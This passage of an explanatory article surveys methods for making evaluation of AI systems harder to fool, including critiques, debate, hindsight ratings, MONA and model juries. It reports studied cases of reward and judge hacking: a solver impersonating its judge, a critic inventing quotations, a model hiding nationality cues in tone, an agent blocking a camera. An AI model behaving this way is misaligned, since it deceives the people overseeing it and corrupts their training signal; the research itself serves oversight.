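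Caring about the outcome helps only if the agent notices the grader's mistake. If neither agent in the diamond example knows about the flaw and both trust the score, both will choose the useless plan. An agent that compares many plans using its own estimates will also tend to choose ones it has overrated. But if it cares about diamonds, it has reason to check for such errors and to avoid searches likely to produce them. Turner accepts that someone could still fool the second child by controlling what he sees, but the child would not be looking for ways to be fooled.

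### Can training produce an agent that cares about the outcome?

Critics replied that Turner's comparison assumes the hardest step has already succeeded. The second mother might have raised a child who values difficulty for its own sake, taking ever harder courses and getting worse marks. Training an AI agent carries the same risk, because people have to decide which behaviour to reward. If an agent shows its camera a picture of diamonds and the evaluator rewards this by mistake, training may produce an agent that cares about pictures of diamonds. Such an agent might check its plans carefully for errors, but it wouldn't see its goal as a mistake.

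One argument for Turner's view is that an evaluator used in training has to judge only what the agent does, whereas a grader that the agent is trying to satisfy has to be right about every plan the agent might think of. Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 would fool either of them. An agent that tries 1,000 random plans in training will probably never find one, but an agent that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about 100.

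This comparison is too favourable to training, because training doesn't leave the agent's behaviour random. Once evaluators reward a misleading plan, the agent produces similar plans more often, which gives evaluators more chances to reward them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained, although nobody had built it to seek high grades. So the argument works best if evaluators make very few mistakes early in training, or catch them before the agent learns from them.

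Turner also argues that an agent's values don't have to be perfect, just as people can love their mothers without an exact definition of love. Critics doubt that imperfect values would be good enough in a very powerful agent. If training had rewarded thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, the agent might make diamonds at first and later fill the universe with quartz. Even an agent that really cares about diamonds may have to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain, and its search for more efficient ways to make them would push it towards borderline cases.

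The critics also argue that a grader doesn't have to be perfect if the actor can't find its remaining errors. The grader could examine the actor's reasoning as well as the finished plan. The reasoning might reveal much more than the plan about the purpose of, say, making a certain DNA sequence and releasing it into a pond. A good grader could also reject any plan that would make the actor more intelligent without improving the grader to match. Turner's estimates suggest that developers won't build such a grader, but the critics think doing so may be no harder than giving an agent the right values.

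Having the agent consider only two or three plans at a time also does not help much. Training may already have shaped how the agent comes up with plans, so all of the plans it considers could exploit the same mistake.

Neither side describes a way to train an agent without some judgement of what is good. They disagree mainly about whether that judgement should only shape the agent during training or also be what the agent optimises for afterwards. Even developers who prefer the first may find it hard to tell which they have produced. An agent that optimises for good grades will behave like one that optimises for good results whenever the evaluators judge correctly, and it may get the better grade when they are wrong.

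## Ways to make human judgement harder to fool

Developers can look for evaluator hacking by judging the same outputs with both ordinary ratings and a slower, more reliable method, such as a full set of tests or several days of expert review. They need outputs from before and after optimisation, and raters who don't know which are which.

Suppose an audit covers 200 outputs from each version of a model, with these results:

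| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Outputs that raters approved | 110 (55%) | 136 (68%) |
| Correct outputs approved | 80 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Approval alone would suggest that training had worked. But 20 of the 26 extra approvals went to wrong outputs, and the false-positive rate rose from 30% to 50%. The standard error of that rise is

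$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.068$$

so the 95% margin is about 13 points either way. The true rise could be anywhere from 7 to 33 points. The margin for correctness is about 10 points, so this audit can't rule out a modest improvement in the model. Smaller effects need much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, developers would need roughly 1,400 wrong outputs from each version.

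Training can also raise the false-positive rate without making any output more convincing. Suppose half of a model's wrong outputs contain obvious errors, which raters accept 10% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which they accept 50% of the time. If training corrects all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the rate rises from 30% to 50%. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by comparing only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

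### When there is no answer key

Nobody can run a full set of tests on a research plan or a summary of a thousand documents. One alternative is for developers to insert known mistakes into outputs that seem sound, mix these outputs with ordinary work and count how many of the mistakes raters catch.

Raters may catch planted errors more easily than the errors that training produces. Suppose they catch 90% of errors of the easier types and 30% of errors of the harder types. If developers plant equal numbers of each, raters catch 60% overall, and seven eighths of the errors they miss are of the harder types. If training then shifts the model's errors to match the mix that raters missed, they catch only 37.5% of the model's errors, while still catching 60% of the planted ones.

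Another option is a sandwiching study, in which non-experts answer questions with a model's help and researchers compare their answers with those of experts. The model's ability lies between the two groups. If non-experts score 50% alone and 65% with help, and experts score 80%, the help has closed half the gap. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Cotra proposed such studies in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran similar experiments on question answering.

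Sandwiching can test help for evaluators only on questions that experts can answer, so developers have to assume that the same help will work on harder ones. Help that exposes a model's ordinary mistakes may also fail once training has selected mistakes that evaluators miss even with the help. A convincing test therefore requires optimising a model against the assisted evaluator and then checking whether the evaluator's verdicts are still accurate.

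### Model-written critiques

The simplest form of help is a second model that points out possible flaws. Elasky and colleagues cite early studies in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in code written by models (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). The critics sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist, which is a bigger nuisance when most outputs are good. If a critic flags 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, and only one output in ten is wrong, more than two thirds of its flags are false alarms.

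Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote outputs that were harder to criticise, but were also better at criticising outputs. Greater capability could therefore make flaws harder for human evaluators to find, or help evaluators find them.

Elasky and colleagues tested critiques with more recent models. One model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. For comparison, the solver also defended its answer to the judge without a critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the work themselves.

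| Solver and critic / judge | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the three pairs that improved, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these explanations from a general difference in ability.

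Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added little. They therefore suggest using a single critique as a cheap way to label answers. But they trained neither the solver nor the critic against the judge, so the result covers only errors that arise without such training.

### Debate

In the version of debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. This gives each system a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

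A board game shows why debate could let a weak judge supervise a strong system. If players have ten possible moves each turn and the game lasts 20 turns in total, there are $10^{20}$ ways to play it. A judge who wants to know whether White can force a win can't examine them all. But one debater can play White and the other Black. If White can force a win and both play perfectly, White wins, and the judge needs to look only at the final position.

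In the general theory, debates whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that this leaves out how a model learns the right answers. Even if a judge can verify a perfect debater, training may not produce one.

The theory also assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a proof with 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and neither side knows which. If the judge has time to check ten steps, the chance of finding the error is 1%. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to identify the wrong step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A judge who rejected every argument too long to check would also reject true conclusions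 that need long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) have proposed a variant called prover-estimator debate to reduce the problem, but obfuscation remains a concern for debate in general.

### What human judges do with a debate

Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in three of them, including one by Khan and colleagues (2024), judges were more accurate with debate than with an adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Such an adviser is a weak baseline, because a judge who trusts it completely is right only half the time. In some of these studies, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, so part of the benefit came from showing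 judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see.

In a larger recent study, neither the judges nor the debaters could see any hidden text. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

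Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who was assigned the right claim half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but people who abandoned their first answer and guessed would also have risen from 41% to about 50%. Accuracy after the debate was less than 8 points better than guessing, which is still too low for a dependable training signal.

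Weighting people's votes by their confidence did better, at 65.3%. Keeping only verdicts with at least 85% confidence did better still, at 75.0%, but discarded almost three quarters of the verdicts. The second method would be vulnerable to optimisation, because a debater could learn to make judges confident.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use an anchoring effect, logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. Each of 369 participants judged one debate, with a bonus for naming the real culprit. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If people would otherwise name the culprit 60% of the time, this would fall to about 51% when the side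 arguing for the wrong suspect used these techniques.

None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own, so the study couldn't establish which of them worked. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. This mild selection makes the results closer to what training might produce than results from random arguments would be. But only one side in each debate used the techniques, and the effects might partly cancel out if training taught them to both sides.

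### Training against a judge who hears both sides

The most direct test of debate under optimisation is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of those judgements that accepted it. The judge stayed fixed during training, and neither model saw the correct answers.

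Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge began to repeat the solver's steps without checking them, and its written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and its reward in that role was the share of votes the solver lost. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up.

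| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on the right answers. The small gain in peak accuracy probably matters less than how long the accuracy lasted, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used half of each batch to train the critic, so some of the delay in hacking may come from gentler optimisation of the solver.

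Training the critic was essential. In preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than having no critic at all, and sometimes did worse. A solver can learn the weaknesses of a fixed critic, so the single critique that worked well in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues may not keep working if the solver is trained against a critic that doesn't change.

But a critic can also learn to hack the judge during training. Without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic was also told to confirm correct solutions, and did so early in training but rarely later, because agreeing earned it no reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and accused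 the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, so further rounds can matter in training even if they add little when labelling a fixed set of answers.

Kenton and colleagues say that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the debaters. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which they discuss, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They also tried showing the judge two solutions at once, as in ordinary preference data, and the solver hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution.

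No people judged these debates, and every problem had a definite answer. A human judge may resist impersonation that fools a small model, but could be more easily fooled by other tactics. On subjective questions, a critic would also find fewer errors that a judge can confirm.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train the system to write solutions that are easy to check. In the prover-verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues (2024), a large model (the prover) writes solutions that a small model (the verifier) assesses. The prover is trained to write both correct and incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on both kinds, and the process repeats, so the verifier learns from errors that were optimised to fool it in earlier rounds.

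Rewarding solutions that a small model can follow requires problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can label the wrong solutions. These solutions also may not be the ones people find clear. Elasky and colleagues point out that the method aims at legible reasoning more than true conclusions. It would therefore suit mathematics or programming better than advice or political questions.

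### Rating after the outcome

Critics and opponents help people judge an output when they see it. Hindsight ratings instead delay the judgement until people know what happened. A customer may be delighted to hear that a television has 8K resolution, but will be less so after unpacking it and finding that it doesn't.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the outcome, because waiting for real ones is slow and could harm people. After a conversation, a language model predicts what the customer would do and what would follow, and the evaluator rates the conversation with this information. The difference from an immediate rating is in whose forecast counts:

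$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \sum_s b(s)\,u(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s w(s)\,u(s)$$

Here $u(s)$ is the value of outcome $s$ to the customer, $b(s)$ is the customer's probability for $s$ after the conversation, and $w(s)$ is the simulator's probability. Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer and one without is worth −1. If the assistant makes the customer 90% sure that the television has 8K, the immediate value of buying is 0.8. If the simulator's probability of 8K is 30%, the hindsight value of buying is −0.4 whatever the assistant claims. Not buying is worth 0, so the assistant then earns more by advising against the purchase.

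The simulator doesn't have to be perfect, since the assistant's claims can't change its forecast, but its errors can still reward false claims. If it wrongly gave the feature a 90% chance, the assistant would gain from any claim, true or false, that led the customer to buy.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models with simulated customers and then tested them on 200 people, who shopped with an assistant's help in ten scenarios. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, and they could return the product. Utility ranges from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

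| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants equally at first, so a company comparing them by immediate ratings would have found no reason to prefer the honest one.

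This test does involve optimisation against the assisted evaluator, and the benefit carried over from simulated customers to real people. But the products' features came from a fixed table that the assistant couldn't change, and the researchers told participants what to want, so the test doesn't cover assistants that win approval by changing people's preferences. Some outcomes, such as the effects of medical or career advice, are also much harder to simulate than a purchase.

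### Optimising one step at a time

Looking at outcomes creates a different risk when a system can shape how people measure them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits the action at step $t$ only with

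$$r_t + a_t$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $a_t$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The system can still make long plans, but training favours only plans whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program, which it had to run against those tests. A separate model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Suppose both trivial and thorough tests earn 1 point, and the program then earns 1 point with trivial tests but only 0.5 with thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 2 points with trivial tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for the tests' own score, which is 1 point either way, so the model gains nothing by making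 its tests easier.

MONA's programs earned less reward than those from ordinary training but did better on a hidden set of thorough tests. The overseer gave exactly the same feedback in both cases and never had to recognise the trick.

Another experiment used the loan summaries described earlier, in which a model learned to convey applicants' nationality through tone. Under MONA, the final decision no longer depended on nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but ordinary training still produced summaries that conveyed it only through tone. The model may therefore have avoided mentioning nationality out of habit rather than to evade the monitor's penalty, which is the usual interpretation.

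In a third experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the task. The agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for a second reward when it was trained ordinarily, but not when it was trained with MONA.

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. A flattering answer wins approval immediately, and so does a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. The system also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step they are judging. Farquhar and colleagues therefore see MONA as a complement to methods such as debate, which might catch errors within a step. They expect MONA to reduce performance, since people won't approve a brilliant move they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

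MONA's protection also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval for a loan summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it, the model again learned to convey nationality in its summaries. This seems to contradict the case for hindsight ratings, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight is the safer choice for very capable systems. The disagreement depends on what the system can influence. In the shop, the outcome was a fact about a product, so revealing it corrected the customer, whereas the outcome in the loan task was another model's decision, which the summary could manipulate. A developer would need to know which case applies, and a system that acts over many steps may face both.

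### Replacing people with model judges

Model judges don't get tired and cost much less than experts, so developers increasingly use them in place of people. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong language models' judgements matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. But a model whose ratings always matched those of the raters in the audit above would also approve 50 of the 100 wrong outputs. Developers should therefore compare model judges' ratings with the careful verdicts, not the ordinary ratings.

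The same 2023 study found that model judges favour longer answers, as people do, and that the order of the answers affects their verdicts. Model judges also tend to prefer their own writing, a bias with no close equivalent in paid raters who judge other people's work. Wang and colleagues warn that the trained model can learn to cater to all these biases. People and models may also share weaknesses for certain kinds of argument. Liu and colleagues used the rewritten detective debates only if they swayed a model judge, and those debates then swayed people. But the study had no unscreened debates for comparison, so it can't show how closely the weaknesses of people and models match.

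Adding more model judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Three such judges with independent errors would reach about 97% by majority vote. But the best jury of three reached 89.61%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

More varied panels may judge more accurately. Carro and colleagues had seven model judges read each debate and then discuss it. When the judges were different models with different assigned personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. With seven copies of one model, it went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be chance. In the panels of identical judges, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, despite being more confident. Nobody trained the debaters against these panels,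 and a debater that had to win over only a majority might learn to exploit this tendency to conform.
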